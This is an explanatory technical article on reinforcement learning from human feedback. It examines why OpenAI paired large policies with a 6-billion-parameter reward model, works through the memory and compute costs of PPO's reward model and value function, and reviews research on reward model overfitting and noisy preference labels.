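# Reward model size in reinforcement learning from human feedback: overfitting, instability and the value function

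## The reward model, the policy and the value function

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model to write answers that people prefer. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Its size is the number of its parameters, the numbers that training sets. Training on a large body of internet text teaches the network to continue text plausibly, but not necessarily to answer questions well, and nobody has a formula for how good an answer is. RLHF therefore collects people's preferences between answers, trains another network to predict those preferences, and uses its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning.

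Researchers first developed the method for simulated robots and Atari games. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used it at OpenAI to make GPT-3 follow instructions in general, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. ChatGPT made the method famous. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as now one part of a longer sequence of training steps.

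The reward model, which predicts human choices, can be smaller than the policy, which writes the answers. OpenAI paired policies of up to 175 billion parameters with a reward model of 6 billion.

### From demonstrations to reinforcement learning

InstructGPT's training starts with supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model, often called the SFT model, already behaves like an assistant.

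Labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four answers gives 6 pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine gives 36, so the 33,000 prompts in this dataset produced far more than 33,000 comparisons.

The reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of a probability for every possible next token. Training on the comparisons adjusts the network until the answers that labelers preferred tend to get the higher number.

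The last stage is reinforcement learning. The policy, which is the language model being trained, starts as a copy of the SFT model and writes answers to a new set of prompts (31,000 in InstructGPT). The reward model scores each answer without human labels, and the learning algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

### What the comparison loss leaves open

The usual loss for a reward model comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength p, and the chance that a judge picks item i over item j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). If one writes each strength as e^r, so that r can be any number, positive or negative, the chance becomes σ(r_i − r_j). Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a reward model r that reads a prompt x and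 an answer y, the loss on one comparison is

−log σ( r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_rejected) ).

Suppose the preferred answer scores 3 and the rejected answer scores 1. The difference of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance that a labeler picks the preferred answer, and the loss is about 0.13. With equal scores, the chance is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the rejected answer leads by 2, the loss rises to 2.13. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's lead grows but never reaches zero, so training can still lower the loss on a pair the model already ranks correctly by pushing the two scores further apart.

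If 100 is added to both scores, they become 103 and 101, but the difference is still 2 and the loss is still 0.13. Lambert points out that only differences matter, so adding the same constant to every score leaves every preference probability unchanged. A reward model can therefore fit its comparisons equally well with scores around 0, 100 or −40.

The loss leaves more than one constant undetermined. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the statistics, gives the condition under which fixing a single constant determines all the scores: the comparisons must link every item to every other, directly or through a chain. RLHF data do not meet this condition. Labelers compare only answers to the same prompt, so no chain connects an answer about insomnia to one about tax law. Each prompt's scores could therefore be shifted by a different constant without changing the loss.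 The prompts share a common scale only because one network, with one set of weights, scores them all.

Developers therefore set the zero point by hand before reinforcement learning begins. Ouyang and colleagues added a constant so that the labelers' demonstrations scored 0 on average, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same with the human-written summaries in their dataset. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) describes a variant that centers the scores on the SFT model's answers to make the reinforcement learning more stable. The zero point doesn't affect which of two answers scores higher, but it matters a great deal for the network that the standard reinforcement learning algorithm needs to predict the score itself.

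### Four networks

That algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and RLHF with PPO keeps four networks running at once.

| Network | What it takes in | What it puts out | Does it change during reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (or actor) | The prompt and the answer so far | A probability for every possible next token | Yes |
| Reference model | The prompt and the answer so far | The probabilities that the starting model gives | No |
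| Reward model | The prompt and the finished answer | One score | No |
| Value function (or critic) | The prompt and the answer so far | A prediction, at each token, of the reward still to come | Yes |

The reference model is a frozen copy of the initial policy. Some newer methods, such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), drop the value function, but PPO relies on it.

The reward model and the value function are easy to confuse because both read text and return a number. In *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain that the reward model evaluates complete answers, while the value function estimates future reward from partial ones. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the policy has written "The capital of Australia is". If the policy completes the answer with "Canberra" 70% of the time (reward 2)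 and "Sydney" 30% of the time (reward −1), the value function should predict the average reward, 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1.

While the reward model stays frozen, the value function has to keep learning because its target depends on the current policy, which changes with every update. In the example, if training raises the share of "Canberra" to 95%, the reward model's scores for the two answers don't change, but the correct prediction for the unfinished sentence becomes 1.85.

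The reward model and the value function have nearly the same architecture. Each is a language model with a layer on top that outputs a single number. The reward model uses that number only at the last token, while the value function uses it at every token. One can therefore start from the other's weights, and both Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues initialized the value function as a copy of the trained reward model. The copy is then trained separately. Stiennon and colleagues kept the value function's parameters completely separate from the policy's, because updates to a shared network could partly destroy the policy's pretrained abilities early in training.

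A value function that begins as a copy of a 6-billion-parameter reward model also has 6 billion parameters. The policy can be a different size, because the reward model and value function only take its text as input and output numbers, and a small network can read text written by a large one. In the summarization work, all three networks were the same size, although they did not have to be.

### How PPO changes the policy

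At the start of each round of PPO, the policy generates an answer to each prompt in a batch. The reward model scores the finished answers, the reference model computes a probability for each token in them, and the value function makes a prediction at each token. InstructGPT used batches of 512 prompts and generated about 256,000 answers during PPO training, which took about 500 rounds.

From these numbers, the algorithm computes an advantage for every token, which estimates how much better the chosen token turned out than the value function predicted. In the example, the prediction before the last word was 1.1. "Canberra" led to a reward of 2, so its advantage is positive and the update makes it more likely. "Sydney" led to a reward of −1, so its advantage is negative and the update makes it less likely. If the value function's zero point had been off by 3, and it had predicted 4.1 instead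 of 1.1, both words would have had negative advantages and PPO would have made both less likely, including the correct one.

PPO limits how far a single batch can move the policy. For each token, it divides the probability under the updated policy by the probability when the policy wrote the answer. With the clip setting of 0.2 used in InstructGPT, the incentive to raise the probability of a token with a positive advantage disappears once this ratio passes 1.2, and the incentive to lower the probability of a token with a negative advantage disappears below 0.8. If a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 10%, that batch gives it no further push beyond 12%. The next batch's ratios are calculated relative to the updated policy.

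Since the count restarts with each batch, clipping cannot stop the policy from drifting far over hundreds of batches. A penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model, restrains this drift. At each token, the algorithm subtracts from the reward an amount proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the starting model's. Ouyang and colleagues used a factor of 0.02. If the policy assigns every token in a 100-token answer twice the probability that the starting model does, the penalty is 100 × 0.02 × log 2, or about 1.4, which would cancel most of a two-point lead in the reward model's score.

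Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It encourages the policy to keep exploring, so that it does not end up writing only one kind of answer. It also keeps the policy from producing texts too different from those the reward model saw in training, because the reward model's scores are least reliable for unfamiliar texts.

The penalty applies at every token, but the reward model's score is applied only at the last one. Training uses the value function's predictions to assign credit or blame for that score to earlier tokens, so errors in those predictions matter a lot.

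### Overfitting, instability and over-optimization

Complaints that a reward model "failed" can refer to at least three different things, and the remedy for one may do nothing for another.

A reward model overfits when it fits its training comparisons, noise included, so closely that its predictions on unseen comparisons get worse. These comparisons can be very noisy. The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on a single pass through the comparisons, because with several passes the loss on unseen comparisons got visibly worse. Their supervised models also began to overfit after one pass, but training them for 16 passes led to better reward scores and human ratings. Overfitting matters more in a reward model because the next stage uses only its predictions.

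The standard check for overfitting is held-out accuracy, the share of unseen human comparisons in which the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four. The models predicted the choices of the remaining group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they had trained on. The drop is small, and the labelers disagreed so often that neither figure could have been much higher.

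Training instability is a failure of optimization in which the loss spikes or diverges, or the result changes sharply with the random seed or the learning rate (the size of the steps that training takes). An overfitted model has learned its training data too well, whereas an unstable run may fail to learn it at all. OpenAI reported instability in training its 175-billion-parameter reward models. Its 6-billion-parameter model was stable but easy to overfit. Changes of up to 50% in the learning rate made little difference to it, but extra passes over the data clearly made it worse.

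Instability can also occur later, during the reinforcement learning run, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, counts it among the central concerns of RLHF. An unstable PPO run does not by itself show that the reward model trained badly, because the cause may be the value function or the policy's learning rate.

Over-optimization can also occur in the reinforcement learning stage, even when every training curve looks healthy. The policy keeps raising the reward model's score while the true quality of its answers stalls or falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that true quality typically improves with the score at first, but then often begins to decline. Measuring true quality with people would take a great many judgments, so experimenters often use a "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They train a second reward model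 on comparisons labeled by the gold model, which is usually much larger, then optimize the policy against the second model and track both scores. If the second model's score rises while the gold score falls, the policy has over-optimized.

Overfitting in the reward model can lead to over-optimization by the policy. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives a toy example with three possible answers. Answer 1 has a true reward of 1, and answers 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. The data compare answers 1 and 2 a thousand times but answers 1 and 3 only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, answer 3 has a 27% probability of winning that one comparison. If it wins, the loss keeps falling as answer 3's score rises without limit above answer 1's, so the reward model overfits to a single unlucky label. A policy that then maximizes the learned score settles on answer 3 and earns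 a true reward of zero, which is over-optimization.

Zhu and colleagues trace both failures to the way this loss handles rarely compared answers. That seems too narrow as a general account of over-optimization. In their example the bad label is already in the data, but a real policy can also write kinds of answers that appear in no comparison, and the reward model may score those wrongly without having overfitted. Fresh comparisons on the new policy's answers help up to a point. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) repeated the whole cycle in simulation with a gold reward model and found that over-optimization shrank from round to round, but that the gains began to level off after three rounds.

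High held-out accuracy is weak evidence that a reward model will score a later policy's answers correctly. The held-out comparisons normally come from the same collection as the training comparisons, and most of InstructGPT's used answers from supervised models, before reinforcement learning had changed how the policy writes. A reward model can therefore score well on them and still give high scores to bad answers that only a later version of the policy would produce. To find those answers, someone has to judge the later policy's output directly.

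## What OpenAI reported in 2022 and what the sizes cost

Ouyang and colleagues give OpenAI's case for a small reward model in only a few sentences of the InstructGPT paper's main text and leave the details to the appendices. They used only reward models with 6 billion parameters (6B) because this saved a lot of compute, and because training at 175 billion parameters (175B) "could be unstable", which made the larger models less suitable as the value function. They kept this explanation in the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

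### The reasons in the appendices

A single 6B reward model scored the answers in every PPO run, whether the policy had 1.3 billion, 6 billion or 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues write that 175B reward models could reach a lower validation loss (the loss on unseen comparisons), but their training was less stable, which made them worse starting points for PPO's value function. Using a 175B reward model and value function would also greatly increase the compute PPO needs. In preliminary experiments, 6B reward models trained stably across a wide range of learning rates and led to equally strong policies.

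The 6B model also gave similar results whether it started from plain GPT-3, the SFT model, or a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on nine public datasets of questions and reasoning problems. OpenAI used the third option for the final model, mostly for historical reasons.

According to the appendix on PPO, keeping the reward model and the value function at 6B in every run also made it easier to compare policies of different sizes. If OpenAI had enlarged the reward model along with the policy, nobody could have told whether a 175B policy did better because of its own size or because of a better reward model.

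The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because OpenAI trained the value function with a learning rate of 9e-6 for the two smaller policies and 5e-6 for the 175B policy. Using the same 6B reward model for every policy may also hold back the largest one. If a 175B policy can write answers with merits that the 6B model does not detect, it receives no reward for those merits, and the comparison understates what a larger policy could learn.

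The complaint about instability concerns the value function's starting weights. The lower validation loss suggests that the good 175B reward models ranked answers better than the 6B ones, and Ouyang and colleagues do not report that 175B models ranked them badly. OpenAI could have used the best of several 175B reward models, with its weights frozen, to score answers and started the value function from a 6B one, but the paper does not describe such a run.

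### What the paper leaves out

Ouyang and colleagues publish no training curves for the 175B reward models and no figure for their lower validation loss. They don't say how many they trained, with how many random seeds, how often training failed, what a failure looked like or what caused it. They do report reward models trained with three seeds in the experiment on held-out labelers, but those were 6B models.

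For supervised fine-tuning, the paper reports trying seven learning rates for the 1.3B and 6B models and five for the 175B model, which ended up with roughly half the learning rate of the smaller ones. It describes no learning rate search for the 175B reward models, so readers cannot tell whether they were unstable at every reasonable setting or only at settings that suited the 6B model.

"Equally strong" is hard to interpret too. The paper doesn't specify how large the policies in the preliminary experiments were, whether people or a reward model judged them, or which value function accompanied the 175B reward models. If OpenAI copied the value function from the reward model, as it did in the final runs, then moving to 175B changed two networks at once. A more accurate reward could have helped the policy about as much as a worse value function hurt it. Equal results would then reveal little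 about the effect of a larger reward model alone.

The report is still credible. It made practical sense for OpenAI to choose the smaller reward model, because it took less compute and was easier to train, and the resulting policies were no worse. But this is weak evidence for a general rule about reward model size.

### How the claim changed in retelling

Later accounts have often treated the report as something closer to a rule. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the method, says Ouyang and colleagues found that training very large reward models can be "unstable and result in overfitting". The original paper does report the instability, but it does not say that training very large reward models results in overfitting.

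The InstructGPT paper attributes overfitting to repeated data, either from extra training passes or from a shuffled dataset in which the same answer appears in several pairs. It never attributes overfitting to model size. The validation loss is also evidence against blaming size, because a reward model that overfits badly should do worse on unseen comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues reported that the 175B models could reach a lower validation loss.

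Chaudhari and colleagues also mention good performance with a reward model 30 times smaller than the policy. That is right for OpenAI's largest policy, which had 175B parameters to the reward model's 6B, a ratio of about 29. But OpenAI also used the same reward model with a 6B policy, where the two were equal in size, and with a 1.3B policy, where the reward model was more than four times as large. Chaudhari and colleagues leave out these two cases.

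*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) contains a less direct version. It notes that InstructGPT used a small reward model, reports that a growing body of work finds large ones more effective, and adds that overfitting is common when training large reward models. The survey cites no experiment for the statement about overfitting and does not attribute it to OpenAI, but a reader could easily assume that overfitting was OpenAI's reason for using a small model.

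The blog post *How InstructGPT is trained* (2025) misreports the result, but not the cause. It says that the 175B reward models were too unstable and that the 6B ones "worked better". Ouyang and colleagues reported that both sizes led to equally strong policies, and that the larger models might achieve lower validation loss.

These differences matter to anyone choosing a reward model today. The original paper's objection about stability applies when the reward model also supplies the value function's starting weights. It has much less force when the training method has no value function, or when the value function starts from another network. Someone who believes that large reward models overfit would avoid them even in those cases, where the remaining objection is cost. The paper gives no breakdown of the cost, but one can work out most of it.

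### Memory

Training a parameter takes eight times as much memory as storing it. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, a paper on fitting large models into GPU memory, itemize the bill for the usual set-up, which combines 16-bit and 32-bit numbers and updates the network with an algorithm called Adam. Each parameter needs:

- 2 bytes for the parameter itself, as a 16-bit number;
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which tells the algorithm how a change in that parameter would affect the loss;
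- 4 bytes for a more precise 32-bit copy of the parameter;
- 8 bytes for two running statistics of past gradients, which Adam uses to set the size of each step.

Training therefore takes 16 bytes per parameter. A frozen network takes only 2, because it needs no gradients or Adam statistics. The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, for example, takes 3 gigabytes (GB) to store but at least 24 GB to train. The 16-byte count fits InstructGPT, since OpenAI used 16-bit weights with 32-bit copies and trained every model with Adam. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) adopts the same count as its convention.

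A 175B policy therefore needs 175 billion × 16 bytes, or 2,800 GB, and its frozen reference copy needs 350 GB. A 6B value function, which PPO also trains, adds 96 GB, and the frozen 6B reward model adds 12 GB. The total is 3,258 GB, or about 3.3 terabytes (TB).

With 175B models for both, the value function grows to 2,800 GB and the reward model to 350 GB, and the total rises to 6.3 TB. The smaller set-up needs at least 41 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, and the larger one needs at least 79.

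Those minimums assume that the GPUs share a single copy of everything, as they do in the system Rajbhandari and colleagues designed. Under ordinary data parallelism, every GPU instead holds a full copy of the network and works on a different part of the batch. The researchers found that this runs out of memory on 32 GB GPUs for models above 1.4 billion parameters.

The totals also leave out activations, the intermediate results that a network stores while processing text and uses again to compute gradients. For GPT-2, activations can take more memory than everything else, at about 60 GB for a batch of 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens. Most developers of large models store only some of the activations and recompute the rest, which takes about a third more computation. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that a 100-billion-parameter model then needs around 60 GB for activations with a batch of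 32. The total without activations is 1,600 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, so activations add fairly little at this scale unless the batches are much larger.

### Arithmetic

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives a similar rule of thumb for computation. The forward pass, in which a network reads text and produces its output, takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about twice as many, so training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token.

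*CWM* (2025), a report on a language model for code, derives the same numbers. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes twice as much computation because it needs gradients for both the weights and the inputs. The rule leaves out the computation needed to relate each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, this computation is small when the network's width (the number of values that represent each token inside it) is well above one twelfth of the text length. InstructGPT's limit was 2,000 tokens, which puts the threshold at about 170. Models with billions of parameters have widths in the thousands, well above that threshold.

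In PPO, the policy spends 2 operations per parameter on generating a token and 6 on learning from it. The value function likewise spends 2 on its prediction and 6 on its update. The reference model and the reward model only read the text, at 2 operations each. For a 175B policy, the memory and arithmetic then look like this:

| Network | Memory, 6B reward model and value function | Memory, 175B reward model and value function | Operations per token, 6B reward model and value function | Operations per token, 175B reward model and value function |
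|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 2,800 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 billion | 1,400 billion |
| Reference model | 350 GB | 350 GB | 350 billion | 350 billion |
| Reward model | 12 GB | 350 GB | 12 billion | 350 billion |
| Value function | 96 GB | 2,800 GB | 48 billion | 1,400 billion |
| Total | 3,258 GB | 6,300 GB | 1,810 billion | 3,500 billion |

Both totals grow by the same factor, (175 + 175) / (175 + 6), or about 1.93. The policy and its reference model are a trained and a frozen network of the same size, and so are the value function and the reward model. The ratio therefore doesn't depend on how much each trained or frozen parameter adds to the total.

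The same formula gives a much larger ratio for small policies. It is (1.3 + 175) / (1.3 + 6), or about 24, for the 1.3B policy and about 15 for the 6B policy. The memory needed for the 1.3B run would have risen from about 131 GB, which fits on two 80 GB GPUs before activations, to almost 3.2 TB. OpenAI wanted one reward model for all its policies, so with a 175B reward model and value function, even its smallest run would have been about as demanding as its largest run was with the 6B pair. The clean comparison and the compute savings were therefore connected reasons for choosing the smaller reward model, although the paper lists them separately.

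### Most of the saving comes from the value function

Going from 175B to 6B saves 3,042 GB in the table. The value function accounts for 2,704 GB (89%) of that and for 80% of the arithmetic saved. The reward model has the same number of parameters and processes the same text, but it never needs gradients, Adam statistics or a backward pass.

The value function produces one output per token instead of one per answer, but the extra outputs add almost no computation. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts 2 operations per output for each unit of the network's width, which is negligible in a network with billions of parameters.

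If OpenAI had kept the 6B value function and enlarged only the frozen reward model to 175B, the memory for a 175B policy would have risen from 3.3 TB to 3.6 TB, about 10%, and the arithmetic by about 19%. A frozen reward model as large as the policy thus adds fairly little memory and arithmetic to PPO. However, the value function could no longer be a copy of the reward model, so an additional training job would be needed to produce its starting weights. Methods such as GRPO have no value function, so they avoid this job and most of the memory and arithmetic that enlarging both models would add.

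### Why a real run may differ from the count

Running time depends on more than the number of operations, because some operations take much longer than others. The reward model can read all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel, but the policy has to write them one at a time, since each depends on the ones before it. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* counts one sequential pass through the whole network for every generated token. Writing a 500-token answer takes 500 passes, during which much of the hardware's capacity can sit idle, while scoring it takes one pass.

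In their paper on *trlX*, a software library for RLHF, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) report that generating answers is the slowest part of PPO and can take up to ten times as long as a combined forward and backward pass. If generation takes ten times as long for a 175B policy, and every other step takes time in proportion to its arithmetic, moving from a 6B to a 175B reward model and value function lengthens the run by about 14%, even though it nearly doubles the number of operations. With faster generation, the slowdown would be closer to the 93% in the table.

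InstructGPT's training recipe lowered the ratio further. PPO had made the policy worse at some public benchmarks, so Ouyang and colleagues mixed in text from GPT-3's original training data, with eight pretraining examples for every PPO answer. Only the policy trains on these examples, so the compute they require doesn't depend on the size of the reward model. If a pretraining example is as long as a prompt and answer together, the examples add 8,400 billion operations for every token in the PPO data. The total becomes 10,210 billion with the smaller reward model and 11,900 billion with the larger one, a difference of 17%.

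One can check this against the 60 petaflop/s-days of compute that Ouyang and colleagues report for the 175B model. A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. PPO used about 256,000 answers, so there were about 2 million pretraining examples. If each example filled the limit of 2,000 tokens, training on them took about 50 petaflop/s-days. The PPO part, with 6B reward and value models and the same length, took at most about 11. The sum is very close to 60. The same method gives about 5 for the supervised fine-tuning of the 175B model, and Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9, so the assumption about length is probably close to how OpenAI counted.

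On these numbers, a 175B reward model and value function would have added at most 10 petaflop/s-days to the largest run, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. Ouyang and colleagues were right that the larger size greatly increases the compute PPO itself needs, but PPO was the smaller part of that run. Training a larger reward model also takes more compute. With 33,000 prompts, at most nine answers to each and at most 2,000 tokens per answer, one attempt at 175B takes up to about 7 petaflop/s-days, compared with about 0.25 at 6B. If training is unstable and takes several attempts, the reward model could add more compute than the larger models add to the PPO run.

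Slow generation and pretraining examples don't affect memory, so the larger set-up still needs 3 TB more, and more GPUs to hold it. Developers can move idle networks out of GPU memory, but Rajbhandari and colleagues cite work in which such transfers took up to half of the training time.

Training fewer parameters is more effective, since only trained parameters need the 16 bytes each. Havrilla and colleagues tested LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. On a 6.9-billion-parameter model, it trained 0.03% of the parameters and cut memory use to a third. They also let the policy, the value function and the reference model share frozen layers, which saved nearly half the memory on larger models without lowering the best reward.

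With LoRA, a 175B value function would need closer to 350 GB than 2,800 GB, so the strongest part of the 2022 argument about computing resources would be correspondingly weaker. But Havrilla and colleagues ran these comparisons on a simple sentiment task with models of at most 20 billion parameters, and measured the policy's reward, not the accuracy of the value function's predictions.

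## Overfitting in reward model training

Overfitting affected even OpenAI's 6B reward model, though it was not the company's stated reason for avoiding 175B reward models. It arises because the training data usually contain one person's choice between two answers, and another person might well have chosen differently.

### Memorizing a single vote

Suppose that 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Over many votes, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the model also predicts 70%, which requires a score gap of ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85. At this gap, each vote for A produces a gradient of size 0.3 that widens the gap, and each vote for B produces one of size 0.7 that narrows it. Each size is the probability the model gave to the opposite vote. Since 70% of votes are for A and 30% are for B, the gradients cancel out (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.3 × 0.7).

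If the data contain only one vote, and it is for A, the gap widens every time training returns to that vote, because there is no vote for B to counteract it. When the gap reaches 5, the loss on the recorded vote has fallen to 0.007, but the expected loss on a new vote is 0.7 × 0.007 + 0.3 × 5.007, or 1.51.

| Score gap (A minus B) | Loss on the recorded vote for A | Expected loss on a fresh vote |
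|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 1.51 |

A model that gives both answers the same score has an expected loss of 0.69, which is lower than that of the model that memorized the vote. Held-out accuracy does not reveal the memorizing model's higher loss, because score gaps of 0.85 and 5 both put A ahead and so agree with 70% of fresh votes. Accuracy suffers only if the recorded vote was one of the 30% for B, in which case memorizing it produces a gap of −5, an expected loss of 3.51 and an accuracy of 30%.

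A neural network scores all answers with the same weights, so it does not store a separate score gap for each pair. In the first epoch, or pass over the data, every comparison is new, so an update usually lowers the loss on later comparisons only if it captures something they share. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) cites experiments in which networks learned general patterns first and fitted noisy examples later. From the second epoch on, pairs repeat, so training can also lower the loss by fitting details that occur in only one pair.

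### How shuffling repeats the same answers

InstructGPT's reward model overfit when it was trained for more than one epoch, which took about 520 updates (33,207 ranked prompts at 64 per batch). Ouyang and colleagues found that it could overfit even within a single epoch if they split the rankings into pairs and shuffled all the pairs together.

A reward model can overfit when comparisons are shuffled individually, because each of K ranked answers appears in K − 1 comparisons. With nine answers, each appears in eight comparisons. Shuffling spreads these across different batches, so the network can update on the same text eight times in one epoch.

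The 36 comparisons from a ranking of nine answers also contain less information than 36 independent votes. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a complete ranking contains at most about as much information as 18.5 yes-or-no choices. If the labeler misjudges one answer, the mistake can affect all eight comparisons that include it.

Ouyang and colleagues solved the problem by putting all comparisons from a prompt into one batch element. The network scores each answer once, the loss averages over all the pairs, and the weights change once. A labeler's mistake is still in the data, but the network no longer updates on it repeatedly within an epoch. The change also saves compute. For a prompt with nine answers, the network computes nine scores instead of 72, which is two for each of the 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues report much better validation accuracy and loss but give no figures.

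### What reward models memorize

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured memorization for each preference pair. They trained 25 reward models on different subsets of the same data, so that each pair was in the training data of 20 models and missing from that of the other five. For each pair, they compared the probability that the two groups of models gave to the human's choice. A larger difference between the groups meant that the models had memorized the pair more.

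They used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and two public datasets, PRISM (about 58,000 comparisons) and Community (about 137,000). Validation loss and accuracy were best after one epoch, but the researchers trained for three to study memorization. The training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, as expected if the models had memorized individual pairs.

Memorization was strongest on easy pairs, where people clearly preferred one answer. Widening the gap between the two answers' scores on these pairs lowered the training loss but did little to improve performance on similar pairs that the model had not seen. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation because memorization would be more useful for difficult exceptions to a general rule.

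The reward models also picked up traces of how researchers had collected the data. In PRISM, where 21 language models wrote the answers, memorization depended most on which one had written each answer. In Community, it depended heavily on whether the labeler had joined in a second wave of recruitment. A held-out set from the same collection contains the same traces, so it can make a reward model look better than it is.

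### Whether larger models overfit more

A larger reward model could plausibly overfit more or less than a smaller one. It has more capacity to fit an unusual preference label without changing its other predictions, so it could memorize noise more easily. But it also starts with better knowledge of language from pretraining, so it may need fewer comparisons to learn what people generally prefer and could gain more from the first epoch, before memorization sets in. The balance may also depend on the amount of preference data.

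Verhoeven and colleagues tested the effect of size most directly by repeating the memorization experiment on a smaller scale, with 1B and 3B models from the same Llama family trained on PRISM. The 3B models fitted the training pairs slightly better but improved little on unseen pairs, so their measured memorization was slightly higher. This is some evidence that size increases memorization. However, predictions on unseen pairs did not get worse, the 3B estimates rest on fewer training runs, and LoRA, used at both sizes, tends to reduce memorization. The researchers decline to draw conclusions about models above 10B.

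Zhu and colleagues trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the same comparisons. With the standard loss, the models began to overfit after one or two epochs. The largest model, 24 times the size of the smallest, did not clearly overfit sooner, although measuring in whole epochs could miss a small difference.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) deliberately added noise by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of comparisons. Accuracy held up until the share reached 30–40%, and the pattern was the same across reward model sizes. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), swapping 16.3% of the labels was enough to halve the average score gap of a reward model built on DeBERTa, while a larger one built on Gemma-2-2B withstood 32.6%. These two models also differ in architecture and pretraining, so size may not be the cause.

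*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) isolates the effect of label noise more cleanly. For each model size, it compares clean labels with a version in which 33.6% of 300,000 labels differ, keeping the starting weights and the order of the comparisons the same. The scaling trend predicted by the paper's theory still held with the noisy labels, though the fit was slightly looser. The experiment does not show whether larger models memorize more of the noise.

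*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the smaller model memorized faster than the larger one and reached its best performance after fewer epochs, contrary to the intuition that greater capacity speeds up memorization. Reward models trained on noisy votes may behave differently, because the models in that study learned to write long chains of reasoning, and their accuracy kept improving after the usual measures of overfitting had worsened.

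None of these experiments establishes whether size itself makes overfitting worse. Researchers who compared 9B and 32B reward models suspect that overfitting to noise affected their results, but the cause remains uncertain. A decisive experiment would train several sizes from one model family on identical comparisons, tune the learning rate separately for each size, and track the loss on votes not used in training over several epochs. To address OpenAI's case, it would also have to include a 175B model. The only evidence at that size is the report that larger models could achieve a lower validation loss.

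### Training for one epoch

The simplest remedy is to stop after one epoch. Meta did this for the reward models behind its Llama 2 chat models, and Cohere did it for a newer language model. Cohere's report on that model, *Command A* (2025), describes a "catastrophic collapse" in reward model performance during a second epoch over the same data. Cohere responded by training the reward model in two stages on different data, first with one pass over about 4 million lower-quality comparisons relabeled by a group of reward models, and then on about 350,000 high-quality comparisons at a much lower learning rate.

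One epoch is a useful default, but training for more can work better. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained reward models with different base models, datasets, learning rates and numbers of epochs. They picked the best model for each combination of base model and dataset, and eight of these 18 models had trained for two epochs.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier findings, because their benchmark mostly measures whether a reward model picks the correct answer out of four. Accuracy can hold steady while the gaps become far too large and the loss gets worse, as in the 70% example. The right number of epochs therefore depends partly on whether a developer needs only the order of the answers or also the size of the gaps.

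### Correcting and softening noisy labels

Random label noise can greatly shrink the reward gap between two responses while doing little damage to accuracy. If 90% of people prefer A, the best-fitting reward gap is 2.20. If 30% of the labels are then swapped at random, A still wins 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66%, of the recorded votes. A model that fits these votes learns a gap of only 0.66, which is 70% smaller but still ranks A first. *Aligning to Illusions* reports that swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. A routine accuracy check would probably miss noise at that level.

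A reward model can stay well above chance even after five epochs of training on badly corrupted labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), an 8B reward model trained for that long scored 84.3% on the benchmark RewardBench with clean labels, 75.7% when half the labels were arbitrary, and 53.2%, close to chance, when all of them were. This model learned from graded preferences with its own loss and regularization, so the result may not carry over to the standard loss.

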